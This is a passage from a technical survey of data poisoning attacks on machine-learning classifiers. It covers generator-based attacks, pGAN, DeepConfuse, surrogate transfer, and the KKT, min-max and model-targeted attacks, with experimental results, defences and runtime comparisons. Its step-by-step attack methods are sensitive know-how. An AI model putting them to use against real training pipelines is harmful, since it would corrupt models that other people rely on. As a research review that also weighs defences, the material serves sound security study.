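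The small family also makes the attack easy to detect. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, found that the poisoning images lie close to one another and near the mean of the target class. They attribute this to both the linear combination and the density objective. One of their defences measures the average distance from each training image to its nearest neighbours, by default the nearest tenth of the data set, and flags images for which it is unusually small. Another uses a distance threshold to find images near the mean of the class opposite to their label. Both identified the poisoning points perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Gulciftci and Gursoy designed these defences for this one attack, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they would work against others. More varied poisoning images would be harder to detect this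 way, but the attacker would have to move them out of the densest region.

### A generator with more weights than the image has pixels

In their 2017 paper, Yang and colleagues also used a second neural network to produce the poisoning image. This generator is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. The MNIST version has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 200 units each and 784 outputs, so it has 353,600 weights, 451 times the number of pixels. The 200-unit layers don't confine the image to a small family, because the attacker keeps changing the weights. Even with the hidden values fixed, changing the 156,800 weights of the last layer could produce almost any image.

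The attack repeats four operations:

1. Let the generator produce a poisoning image and update the target network once on it.
2. Run a group of normal images through the updated network, and compute their total loss and its gradient with respect to the pixels of the normal images.
3. Weight this gradient by a reward that depends on how the loss changed since the previous round, and use it to update the generator.
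4. Produce a new poisoning image and start again, until the loss settles.

The saving comes from step 2, where one backward pass replaces the direct gradient method's separate test of every pixel. The 353,600 weights make the search space larger.

The gradient in step 2 is also the wrong one, strictly speaking. It describes how to change a normal image so that the network misclassifies that image, whereas the attacker needs a gradient that describes how changing the poisoning image alters the network. The line-fitting example shows that the two gradients can point in opposite directions. Start with a slope of 1, which fits the clean point (1, 1) exactly, and make one training update with a step size of 0.1 on a poisoning point at (1, −1). The slope falls to 0.8, and with half the squared error as the loss, the loss on the clean point is 0.02. Its derivative with respect to the clean point's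 *x* is −0.16, so using that gradient would move the poisoning point left. Its derivative with respect to the poisoning point's *x* is +0.06, so moving the poisoning point right would do more damage. The method has to correct such mistakes by trial and error, using a reward that penalises an update if the loss does not rise afterwards.

Yang and colleagues compared the lowest accuracy that each method reached. Without an attack, the networks scored 96.8% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10.

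| Normal images in the group | MNIST, generator | MNIST, direct method | CIFAR-10, generator | CIFAR-10, direct method |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 16.59% | 8.84% | 20.74% | 20.51% |
| 100 | 17.03% | 9.64% | 20.88% | 20.91% |
| 10 | 16.41% | 9.67% | 23.40% | 20.81% |

On MNIST the direct method did clearly more damage, reducing the network's accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. On CIFAR-10 the two methods did nearly equal damage except with the smallest group. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator suits larger networks better. It might equally mean that the direct method works less well on CIFAR-10. Because each data set was tested with a different network, the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

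The drops in accuracy look large because the attack models one training update on one poisoning image. With a group of 100, a mislabelled MNIST image lowered accuracy to about 70% before the attacker changed any of its pixels. In a full training run, one bad image among a thousand has far less influence, and later updates on clean data can undo its effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regularly retraining a much larger network could weaken the attack.

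### Learning to produce many poisoning images

A generator makes more sense when the attacker needs many images, because she trains it once and can then produce each image with a single pass through the network. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues, 2019) uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. The paper's version, pGAN, adds a classifier that stands in for the target.

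The generator takes 100 random numbers as input and has about 1.7 million weights, as many as there are pixels in 2,150 MNIST images. The attacker optimises the weights but not the input. For each update of the generator, she updates the discriminator and the classifier four times each. The generator is trained to fool the discriminator and to raise the classifier's loss, and a constant α between 0 and 1 sets the balance between these two goals. At α = 1 it is trained only to imitate real images, and at α = 0 only to raise the classifier's loss.

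This attack also changes the objective, since the generator raises the classifier's loss on the poisoning images instead of on validation data. The attacker looks for images that carry a plausible label but are hard for the current classifier to fit. She avoids the hypergradient entirely because she never computes how training responds to a poisoning point, but she may find images that are hard to classify and yet do little harm in training.

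The first test used MNIST 3s and 5s, with 500 training images of each and poisoning images labelled as 5s. A defender filtered the training data with outlier detectors before training a network. With α = 0.1, the test error rose from 2.5% to just over 12% when 40% of the training set was poisoned. The poisoning images replaced genuine 5s, so four out of five images with that label were poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual limit on an attacker's share below 30%. The effect was smaller still on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format, and at 20% poisoning it shrank as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

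A narrower goal needed much less data. The attacker tried to make a classifier of all ten digits, trained on 10,000 images, misclassify 3s as 5s. With 4% poisoning, the share of 3s misclassified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error increased only slightly.

pGAN did more damage than label flips that the researchers had restricted to hard-to-detect images. Muñoz-González and colleagues did not compare it with optimising the pixels, because back-gradient optimisation would have taken too much computation for networks and data sets of this size. So the experiments show that the generator makes attacks on a larger scale possible, and leave open how much damage it gives up for that.

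### One network for a whole data set

In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) used a generator in a setting where it does reduce the number of variables. Their clean-label attack changes every training image. Their subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 2,600 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so optimising each image separately would mean choosing 391 million values. They instead trained one network that takes an image and returns the noise to add to it. If the network's decoder mirrors its encoder, it has about 350,000 weights, roughly a thousandth of the number of pixel values. The network is convolutional, so its number of weights does not depend on the size or number of images.

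The DeepConfuse attack keeps the bilevel objective. The attacker trains a classifier on the noisy images and records its parameters along the way. From each recorded set of parameters, she then takes one training step on noisy images, measures the resulting loss on clean images, and adjusts the noise network to increase that loss. This is unrolling with *T* = 1, repeated along the whole training path. She runs this procedure 500 times in all, training a new classifier each time. Simply alternating updates to the classifier and the noise network did not converge.

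| Data | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy after training on noisy images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.3% | 0.25% |
| ImageNet, two classes | 0.1 | 88.5% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.032 | 77.3% | 28.8% |

On MNIST, the classifier did far worse than random guessing, so it must have learned a systematically wrong rule. The likely cause is that the classifiers relied on the noise as an easy clue to the label, instead of on the objects. When Feng and colleagues showed their classifiers only the noise, the classifiers still predicted the right label in 73–95% of cases, depending on the data set. The damage carried over to other network designs and, on MNIST, even to random forests and SVMs.

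A shared network is well suited to such clues, because it can apply the same pattern to every image of a class. DeepConfuse is therefore the best evidence here that an attacker can optimise far fewer variables and still do severe damage. But its attacker controls the entire training set. The method helps less if she can inject only a few images, because ten MNIST images have only 7,840 pixel values, far fewer than the noise network has weights. Feng and colleagues also did not test optimising each image's noise separately, which might have done even more damage.

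### Smooth images and generator inputs

Two other families would keep the bilevel objective but optimise fewer variables for each injected image. In the first, the attacker replaces pixels with the discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG compression, which expresses an image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. If she optimises only the eight lowest frequencies in each direction, she has 64 unknowns for an MNIST image and 192 for a colour image of any size. To get their gradient, she applies the same transform to the pixel gradient and discards the higher frequencies. This rules out details narrower than about four pixels on MNIST and about 32 pixels on a photograph 224 pixels wide. Whether that matters depends on how much of the pixel gradient lies in the finer waves, which she can measure before she starts.

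In the second family, the attacker optimises the inputs, often called the latent code, of a trained generator of realistic images while keeping its weights fixed. With 100 inputs per image, as in pGAN, 60 poisoning images would have 6,000 unknowns instead of 47,040. Backpropagation through the generator converts each pixel gradient into a gradient over the inputs. Because the generator is non-linear, the directions in which the image can change vary from step to step, and the search may encounter local optima that do not exist in pixel space.

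Such a generator can produce only images that resemble its training data, and this restriction may weaken the attack more than having fewer variables to optimise does. The pGAN researchers also tested their attack on points with just two features, where *d* does not limit the optimisation. When the generator did not have to fool the discriminator, it placed the poisoning points far from the genuine data, and they did a lot of damage to a logistic regression. Adding that requirement moved the points close to the genuine data and made the damage very small.

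## Can a cheaper model or a fixed target replace repeated retraining?

An attacker can optimise every pixel and still avoid much of the computation. She can optimise her images against a surrogate model that trains quickly, then use them on the real target. She can also choose a bad set of parameters in advance and look for images that make training end there, so she doesn't have to compute the hypergradient.

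### A linear model in place of a network

The convolutional network in the 2017 experiments has about 450,000 parameters. If an attacker replaces it with a logistic regression on the same three digits, the number of parameters falls to 2,355 and the Hessian shrinks from 1.6 terabytes to 44 megabytes. With a ridge penalty, training has a single solution, so she can train until implicit differentiation gives an accurate hypergradient. However, the image still has 784 pixels to optimise, and the hypergradient is accurate for the logistic regression rather than for the network she wants to poison.

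Surrogate models are usually associated with attackers who don't know which model they face. Muñoz-González and colleagues also include attackers who know the learning algorithm but cannot solve the bilevel problem for it.

### Retraining only the last layer

Developers with few images often take a network already trained on a large collection, freeze all its layers except the last, and train a new last layer on their own data. Koh and Liang attacked a two-class image classifier of this kind in their 2017 paper on influence functions. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe the target as a logistic classifier trained on the features from the network's penultimate layer.

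The same paper's Dogfish dataset consists of dog and fish photographs. Each photograph has 268,203 colour values at 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for the network, Inception-v3. The network reduces these to 2,048 numbers, so a two-class logistic regression on those numbers has 2,049 parameters.

Write φ for the features that the frozen layers compute from the poisoning image. The attacker first finds the hypergradient over φ, as for any logistic regression, and then converts it into a gradient over pixels:

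$$\nabla_{x_c} V = J_{\varphi}^{\top}\, \nabla_{\varphi} V.$$

*J*<sub>φ</sub> describes how each feature responds to each pixel, and one backward pass through the network computes the product without forming *J*<sub>φ</sub> itself. The Hessian takes up 34 megabytes whatever the size of the photograph, compared with about 575 gigabytes for a logistic regression directly on the pixels. Retraining is also fast, because the attacker can compute the features of the clean photographs once and store them. The number of pixels *d* affects only the passes of the poisoning image through the network.

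If the victim freezes those layers, the attacker loses nothing, because the victim trains only the logistic regression. If the victim trains all the layers, the features change during training, and the calculation does not include that change.

### Transfer on spam, ransomware and digits

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested how well poisoning points transfer between three models: logistic regression, Adaline (a linear classifier trained on the squared error) and a small neural network with ten hidden units. They used Spambase and a dataset of ransomware and harmless programs, with 100 training examples, 400 validation examples and up to 20 poisoning points. The attacker knew the training data, and only the learning algorithm was unknown.

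When the attacker optimised directly against each model on Spambase, 15% poisoning raised the error of the linear models to as much as 30% and that of the network to 25%. Points made for one linear model did almost the same damage to the other, and less but still noticeable damage to the network. Points made for the network did much less damage to the linear models.

On MNIST, transfer failed in both directions. Ten images optimised against logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and ten images optimised against the network affected logistic regression about as much as random label flips. The second result occurred because the attack on the network had barely changed the images. The first is harder to interpret, because even the direct attack on the network did not raise its error significantly. Logistic regression may have been a poor surrogate for the network, or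 ten images among a thousand may have been too few for any attack.

### What makes poisoning points transfer

Demontis and colleagues derived a simple approximation for the damage that a transferred attack does. Let *g*<sub>s</sub> be the hypergradient computed on the surrogate and *g*<sub>t</sub> the one she would get from the target. If the attacker moves her image a short distance ε in the direction of *g*<sub>s</sub>, the target's validation loss rises by about

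$$\varepsilon\,\lVert g_t\rVert \cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of *g*<sub>t</sub> depends on the target alone, and regularisation tends to reduce it. The cosine measures how well the surrogate matches the target. At an angle of 60 degrees, the attacker gets half the increase of a direct attack. Two unrelated directions in a space of 784 pixels typically have a cosine of about 1/28 in size, so a surrogate with nothing in common with the target would achieve less than 4%.

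A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss surface changes when the attacker trains the surrogate on a different data sample. If the peaks move from sample to sample, an image at one of the surrogate's peaks may not be near a peak for the target.

The main poisoning experiment used MNIST 8s and 9s, with 500 training images, 1,000 validation images, 1,000 test images and up to 125 poisoning images (20% of the poisoned training set). The surrogates were linear SVMs, SVMs with a radial basis function kernel, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, each with strong and weak regularisation. The targets also included random forests, which combine many decision trees, and three neural networks. All results are averages over ten random splits.

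The best surrogates were generally regularised about as strongly as the target. The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients correlated with the ratio of the transferred attack's damage to the direct attack's. Some transferred attacks did more damage than direct ones, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss surface helped the search find a better optimum. The stability of the loss surface mattered less, and for SVM surrogates more variation even helped.

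The transferred attacks worked poorly against random forests, and against neural networks when the surrogate was a strongly regularised linear model. Demontis and colleagues suggest that such flexible models can fit the odd-looking poisoning images without changing their predictions on other images. If so, a surrogate with a gradient similar to the target's would not help the attacker much, because the target's gradient is small.

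A second experiment used photographs of six famous people, with 300 training images. It confirmed the main findings, but strongly and weakly regularised surrogates did not differ significantly in how well their attacks transferred. The researchers attributed this to the small training set. An attacker who wants to match the target's regularisation must first estimate it, and she cannot measure the cosine without access to the target.

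### Choosing the parameters first

A surrogate makes each hypergradient quicker to compute. Fixing the trained parameters in advance removes the need for one. In the line-fitting example, with a clean point at (1, 1) and a poisoning point at (*x*, −1), suppose the attacker wants training to produce a slope of −0.2. Training ends at a slope *w* only if the gradient is zero there:

$$(w - 1) + x\,(wx + 1) = 0.$$

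With *w* = −0.2, this simplifies to *x*² − 5*x* + 6 = 0, so the poisoning point goes at *x* = 2 or *x* = 3. The attacker finds it by solving one quadratic, without training a model or computing how the trained model changes with *x*.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang used this idea against linear classifiers in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), calling the chosen parameters decoy parameters. Good decoy parameters give a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean training data, because otherwise a small number of poisoning points could not make training produce them.

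To find candidate targets, the attacker trains a model on clean data and picks out the test examples with a high loss. She flips their labels, adds several copies of each to the training set, and trains again. The clean model already fitted these examples badly, so a model that fits the flipped labels need not be much worse on the clean data. Trying several loss thresholds and numbers of copies gave 99 candidates for the Enron collection of spam and ordinary emails, and the researchers kept 48.

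### The KKT attack

The KKT attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. Given decoy parameters *w̃*, the attacker looks for poisoning points whose loss gradients cancel the gradient of the clean training objective at *w̃*.

For a linear SVM, every poisoning image inside the margin adds −*y*<sub>c</sub>*x*<sub>c</sub> to the training gradient, so only the sum of the images with each label matters. The attacker can therefore replace 200 different images with the same label with 200 copies of their average. Koh and colleagues prove that one distinct point per class is enough for a two-class SVM or logistic regression, as long as the permitted points of each class form a convex set, as images with pixel values between 0 and 1 do.

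Let *g* be the gradient of the clean objective at *w̃*, and let *q*<sub>+</sub> and *q*<sub>−</sub> be the numbers of copies with each label. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-}\; \lVert g - q_+ x_+ + q_- x_- \rVert^2,$$

while keeping both images inside the margin and within the permitted range. This problem is convex for fixed numbers of copies. She tries several ways of dividing the copies between the labels, measures the error of each resulting model, and keeps the most damaging.

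For MNIST 1s against 7s, with 13,007 training images, 3% poisoning means 390 images. Optimising them separately would involve 305,760 pixel values, while using copies of two distinct images would involve 1,568. The saving is smaller with more classes, since an SVM for all ten digits may need 90 distinct images.

The attacker still has to retrain, because she trains one model to find each decoy and another to test each solution. With 48 candidates and the seven divisions that the researchers tried on Enron, she tests at most 336 solutions. In the earlier example of gradient ascent on 60 separate points, she trained the model 12,000 times.

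### The min-max attack

The min-max attack builds on a method that Steinhardt and colleagues had introduced in 2017. It replaces the test loss with the loss on the poisoned training set. The attacker now maximises the same quantity that training minimises, so for a convex loss she can search for the points and the parameters together:

1. Find the permitted example with the highest loss under the current parameters, trying each label.
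2. Take one gradient step on the clean data and that example.
3. After an initial period, add each example found in this way to the poisoning set.
4. Repeat until the set contains *q* points.

Each new point takes one training step instead of a full training run. For a two-class linear model, the search in step 1 takes only *d* comparisons if the pixel range is the only limit, because the worst image for a given label has each pixel at 0 or 1, depending on the sign of that pixel's weight.

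However, a high training loss does not always mean a high test loss, because the model may fit the poisoning points poorly and still fit the clean data. Koh and colleagues therefore use only poisoning points with a low loss under the decoy parameters, which pushes training towards those parameters. The attack handles several classes without a search over label proportions, but it works only as an availability attack.

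### Speed and damage against data cleaning

Koh and colleagues tested their attacks against defenders who remove the most unusual 5% of each class before training. A defender may judge how unusual a point is by its distance from the class mean, that distance along the line between the two class means, its loss, its distance from a low-dimensional subspace that contains most of the data, or its distance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.

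The attacks constrain the poisoning points to stay close to the class means and place many copies together, so that each point has close neighbours. The decoy parameters also help the attacker keep the points' loss low.

The researchers compared both attacks with an influence attack, which uses gradient ascent, with hypergradients computed by conjugate gradient. This attack also optimises only two distinct points. The table gives the results for an SVM on the Enron dataset, which has 4,137 training emails with 5,116 features. The SVM's error was about 3% without poisoning.

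| Attack | Test error at 3% poisoning | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

The KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack, even though only the influence attack used a graphics card. Both attacks choose 10,232 feature values, so the number of variables cannot explain the difference in speed. Koh and colleagues identify multiplying the inverse Hessian by a vector as the influence attack's main bottleneck. The exact speed ratio depends on the implementations and on the 17% threshold.

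Enron emails have more features than CIFAR-10 images, and IMDB film reviews have 89,527, about 29 times as many as CIFAR-10 images. The influence attack was too slow to run on IMDB, which also has 25,000 training examples, but the KKT and min-max attacks raised the error there from 12% to as much as 29%.

The paper also tests a stronger label-flip baseline than the usual random one. On Enron, an attacker who searched for the most harmful flips raised the error by just two percentage points at 3% poisoning, even though the defender used only the distance from the class mean.

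Results on images were weaker. On all ten MNIST digits, the min-max attack with 3% poisoning raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7–15.2%, depending on the defence. For the two smaller image tasks, the paper reports only the influence attack, which raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on MNIST 1s against 7s. The Dogfish attacker could choose any values for the 2,048 network features, even values no real photograph could produce, so that result is weak evidence of what an attacker who has to submit an image could do.

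### Attacking with the wrong settings

All these results assume that the attacker knows the test set and the defender's training procedure. Koh and colleagues relaxed these assumptions on Enron. When the attacker used the training data instead of the test set, the errors fell to 10.9% for the influence attack, 16.5% for KKT and 19.0% for min-max. The influence attack maximises the loss on the test examples directly, so it was the most prone to overfitting them.

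In another test, the attacker assumed the hinge loss and the defender used the logistic loss. In a third, the defender stopped training after a single pass over the data. Neither change helped the defender much unless she also removed points with a high loss. The attacker must predict the trained model correctly to control the loss of the poisoned points, so even a small mismatch can expose those points.

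On Enron, when the defender removed points far from the class mean, stronger regularisation generally raised the error. This contradicts Demontis and colleagues, who found weakly regularised models more vulnerable. Koh and colleagues suggest that a strongly regularised model is less able to fit both the poisoning points and the clean data. They attribute the disagreement partly to their use of defences and partly to the small training set in the MNIST experiment, which had 500 images for 784 pixels. The second reason is not very convincing, because Enron also has fewer training examples than features. A more likely reason is that Demontis and colleagues optimised a new attack against each target, while the Enron attacker kept the same points when the defender's regularisation changed.

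### A target with a convergence guarantee

The KKT attack does not guarantee that training ends near the decoy parameters, and the attacker has to choose the number of poisoning points before she starts. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, add points one at a time instead:

1. Train the model on the clean data and all poisoning points so far.
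2. Find the permitted example whose loss under this model exceeds its loss under the target parameters by the most.
3. Add that example to the training set and repeat until the largest difference is small enough.

Both models are fixed during step 2, so the attacker searches over the pixels without computing how they would affect training. The target model fits each new point much better than the current model does, so training on that point pulls the current model towards the target.

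In the line-fitting example with a target slope of −0.2, the attacker starts from the clean slope of 1. The loss difference for a point with label −1 is largest at *x* = 3, and adding this point moves the slope to exactly −0.2.

The guarantee covers convex training with suitable regularisation and targets that training could reach with some set of permitted data. After *q* poisoning points, the largest remaining loss difference is at most

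$$\frac{\alpha(q) + L(\tilde w) - L(w_0)}{\gamma\, q}.$$

*L* is the total loss on the clean data, *w*<sub>0</sub> the parameters learned from clean data alone, and γ a constant that depends on the task and the target. The term α(*q*) grows only logarithmically with *q*, so the bound falls towards zero. It falls sooner for targets with a low loss on the clean data, which supports how Koh and colleagues choose their decoys. The bound does not contain *d* explicitly, although γ and the losses may depend on the features.

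Suya and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the number of points needed to produce a given target. In the line-fitting example, using half the squared error, the loss on the clean point is 2 at a target slope of −1 and ½ at a slope of 0, a difference of 1.5. Each poisoning point can offset at most ½ of this difference. With fewer than three points, a slope of 0 would therefore have a lower total loss than the target, and training would not produce the target. Comparing the target with slopes closer to −1 raises the bound to eight, and eight copies at *x* = ½ are enough to produce a slope of −1.

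The one-at-a-time method needs many more points. It again begins with *x* = 3, a poor choice for this target, and then needs at least 32 further points to compensate. The method is guaranteed to converge but may choose points inefficiently.

The experiments on MNIST 1s and 7s assumed a defender who does not clean the data. Clean accuracy was about 99%. The KKT attack received the same target and the same number of points.

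| Model and intended error | Poisoning points | Lower bound | Accuracy, Suya and colleagues | Accuracy, KKT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SVM, 5% | 1,737 | 874 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| SVM, 10% | 5,458 | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| SVM, 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| Logistic regression, 5% | 756 | – | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| Logistic regression, 10% | 2,113 | – | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| Logistic regression, 15% | 3,907 | – | 87.1% | 97.1% |

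The two attacks did similar damage to SVMs. Against logistic regression, the KKT attack mostly failed because its optimisation problem is no longer convex and becomes very hard to solve. The objective in step 2 is not concave for logistic regression either, but random restarts were enough to make the search work.

The lower bounds suggest that poor optimisation was not the main obstacle on this data. Even a perfect optimiser would need at least 874 poisoned images, or 6.7% of the clean training set, to produce the SVM that reached 94.6% accuracy. Koh and colleagues' influence attack, which failed on the same digits, was allowed only 3%. But the bound applies to one set of parameters, and another model with the same error might need fewer images. On Dogfish, which has more features but only 1,800 training examples, 169 poisoned points lowered the SVM's accuracy from 98.5% to 71.7%.

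This method also retrains the model for every point it adds, which means 5,458 times for the second row of the table. Adding two copies at a time halved the running time on MNIST and reduced the attack's success by at most 0.7%. Suya and colleagues argue that a few gradient steps could replace each full training run, but they did not do this in their experiments.

### Targets out of reach

Fixing the target parameters in advance can lead to a weaker attack when the attacker has too few poisoning points to reach them. Suppose she aims for a slope of −1 in the line-fitting example but can add only one point. No position makes the training gradient zero at that slope, so the KKT attack chooses the position where the gradient is smallest, *x* = ½. Training then gives a slope of 0.4 and a validation loss of 0.36, while a point at *x* ≈ 2.41 would have given a loss of 1.46. The point that minimises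 the gradient at the target may not be the one that brings the trained model closest to it.

Koh and colleagues found that aiming for a very damaging decoy and missing it sometimes did more harm than exactly reaching a less damaging one, so they tested many decoys and kept whichever gave the highest error after training. An attacker with only one decoy cannot make this comparison.

A neural network can have many points with zero gradient, and training from a different random start may reach a different one. Gradient cancelling, a later attack, applies the zero-gradient condition to networks, so it cannot guarantee that the victim's training will reach the parameters the attacker chose.

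## What do experiments show about the effect of feature count?

Yang et al. and Cinà et al. both timed their attacks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3.9 times as many pixel values. Each poisoning point should take about 3.9 times as long on CIFAR-10 if the work grows in proportion to the number of features *d*, and about 60 times as long if the attacker inverts the Hessian of a two-class linear model. The timings can test these predictions only roughly, because both groups changed other things along with the images.

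### Seconds per poisoning image

Yang and colleagues measured the average time to make one poisoning image on a GeForce GTX 1080 graphics card with the direct method, which tests every pixel separately, and the generator. Both methods use a group of normal images to measure the damage.

| Normal images in the group | Direct, MNIST | Direct, CIFAR-10 | Ratio | Generator, MNIST | Generator, CIFAR-10 | Ratio |
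|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 345.85 s | 3,447.8 s | 10 | 3.88 s | 14.40 s | 3.7 |
| 100 | 36.18 s | 580.70 s | 16 | 3.41 s | 11.69 s | 3.4 |
| 10 | 4.18 s | 259.60 s | 62 | 3.84 s | 12.56 s | 3.3 |

The direct method took 10 to 62 times as long on CIFAR-10, so the extra pixels account for only part of the slowdown. The target network also changed, from a small one with 64 hidden units to the convolutional LeNet, and the attack may have needed a different number of rounds, so the experiment cannot show how much each factor contributed.

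The ratio varies so much because the CIFAR-10 times include a large fixed part. On MNIST, each additional normal image adds about 0.35 seconds, and almost nothing else takes time. On CIFAR-10, each one adds 3.2–3.6 seconds, about ten times as much, but the attack also takes another 220–260 seconds however small the group is. A possible cause is that the attacker has to update LeNet again for every changed pixel. (This breakdown assumes that the number of rounds did not depend on the size of the group.)

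These times are also a poor measure of the amount of arithmetic. With 1,000 normal images, one round on MNIST takes about 40 billion multiplications, which the graphics card could do in well under a second. Unless the attack ran for hundreds of rounds, most of the 346 seconds were overhead, such as starting many small calculations one after another.

The number of normal images affected the running time more than the choice of data set did. Using 10 normal images instead of 1,000 made the direct method 83 times as fast on MNIST and 13 times as fast on CIFAR-10, and the lowest accuracy it reached hardly changed. The generator's speed advantage also depends on the number of normal images. Yang and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 239 times on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 normal images, but the generator was only 9% faster on MNIST with 10.

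The generator's own times rose by a factor of 3.3 to 3.7, close to the increase in pixels. But the CIFAR-10 generator was also deeper, with six layers, so the match may be a coincidence.

### A 64-fold slowdown for logistic regression

Cinà and colleagues used the same type of model on both data sets, which makes their timings more informative. They timed two bilevel attacks, one on linear SVMs and one on logistic regression, and their own BetaPoisoning, which never retrains the model. A larger *C* means weaker regularisation. Times are in seconds for a complete attack, with poisoning points making up 20% of the training set.

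| Classes | SVM, *C* = 1 | SVM, *C* = 100 | Logistic regression, *C* = 1 | Logistic regression, *C* = 100 | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 4 against 0 | 123 | 149 | 261 | 460 | 11 |
| MNIST, 9 against 8 | 132 | 168 | 285 | 458 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, frog against ship | 116 | 40 | 16,851 | 6,386 | 7–9 |
| CIFAR-10, horse against ship | 79 | 47 | 17,789 | 7,030 | 6–7 |

At *C* = 1, the attack on logistic regression took 64 times as long for images of frogs and ships as for images of 4s and 0s, close to the 60-fold increase expected if running time grows with the cube of the number of features. The attack on the SVM took about the same time on both, which also fits the theory, because the SVM attacker solves a linear system whose size depends on the training examples, not the pixels.

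The agreement for logistic regression is weaker than it looks. The MNIST attack made 100 poisoning points and the CIFAR-10 attack made 75, and the time per point rose 86-fold, from 2.6 to 225 seconds. The CIFAR-10 runs also used fewer clean training images (300 instead of 400) and half as many validation images, which should have made them faster. Times varied by 12–15% between runs. At *C* = 100, the total time rose only 14-fold, or about 19-fold per point.

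Regularisation does not change the size of the Hessian, so the time needed to invert it cannot explain the difference between 64 and 14. Raising *C* from 1 to 100 increased the attack time on logistic regression by 76% for 4s and 0s but cut it by 62% for frogs and ships. The number of steps probably changed. If each step takes 60 times as long on CIFAR-10, more pixels did not consistently mean more steps, because the attack needed about 1.4 times as many steps per point there as on MNIST at *C* = 1 but only about 0.3 times as many at *C* = 100.

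The absolute times make the cubic explanation plausible. Demontis and colleagues, who designed this attack, typically needed about a hundred steps for it to converge. If it took as many steps here, each step took about 0.03 seconds on MNIST and 2.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, which is roughly how long one processor core needs to invert matrices with 785 and 3,073 rows.

Even if the inversion caused the slowdown, the attacker could have avoided it by inverting a smaller matrix. The poisoned CIFAR-10 training set has only 375 examples, so she could have used the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula to replace the matrix of 3,073 rows with one of about 375, which takes about 1/550 of the work to invert. Both bilevel attacks came from the same software library, SecML, and another implementation could give a very different ratio.

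For frogs and ships at *C* = 1, the bilevel attack on logistic regression took 146 times as long as the one on an SVM, with the same 3,072 features, number of poisoning points and amount of training data. On MNIST, it took only about twice as long. The effect of the feature count therefore depends heavily on how the attacker computes the gradient.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out that small training sets make attacks that create poisoning points one by one look more practical than they are, because few points are needed. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so poisoning 20% of a full two-class set would take 2,500 points. At 225 seconds per point, the attack on logistic regression would run for six and a half days, even if the larger training set did not slow down each step.

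### A test that changes only the number of pixels

A search found no published timings in which only the number of features varies. An easy way to run such a test would be to replace every pixel in MNIST images with a two-by-two block of pixels, each with half the original value. Each enlarged image would have 3,136 pixels, slightly more than the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The dot product of any two images would stay the same, because each product of two pixel values would become four products, each a quarter as large.

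A linear SVM or a ridge-penalised logistic regression therefore makes the same predictions on the enlarged digits as on the originals. The hypergradient has the same value in all four pixels of a block. If the experimenter also halves the permitted range, to between 0 and 0.5, the attack follows the same path as on the originals, takes the same number of steps and does the same damage. Any increase in running time must then come from handling more pixels.

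If the software inverts the full Hessian, each inversion should take about 64 times as long. With conjugate gradient, the whole attack should take about four times as long, because the number of solver iterations would not change. The SVM attack should take at most four times as long.

The enlarged digits contain no new detail, so this test cannot show whether more detailed images make the search harder. An experimenter could test this by shrinking the same CIFAR-10 photographs to 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 pixels, then attacking the original and both smaller versions with the same numbers of training, validation and poisoning images. She should record the training time, gradient time and number of steps separately. Resolution also affects how well the classifier works, so she should compare how long each attack takes to raise the error by a given amount, rather than how long it runs before it stops.

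### Do more features make poisoning more harmful?

Koh and colleagues found that the IMDB film review data set, which has 89,527 features, was slow to attack but still easy to damage.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated limits on the damage any attack can do to a linear SVM if the defender removes outliers. Their defender knows the true mean of each class and discards points that lie too far from their class mean, either in overall distance or along the line between the two class means.

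For any fixed parameters, an attacker does the most harm by repeating the permitted point with the highest loss. The training loss after any attack is therefore at most the clean training loss plus the poisoned share times that highest loss. Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the parameters that minimise this upper limit. The limit also applies to test data if the training set is large enough to be representative and removing outliers has little effect on the clean data.

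The researchers applied the method to MNIST 1s and 7s, with 784 pixels, and to the Dogfish photographs, with 2,048 network features. Even with 30% poisoning, no attempted attack raised the error above 4% on either data set. The calculated upper limits on the error were 7% and 10%, so poor optimisation was not the reason the attacks failed under this defence. On IMDB, however, 3% poisoning raised the error from 12% to 23%.

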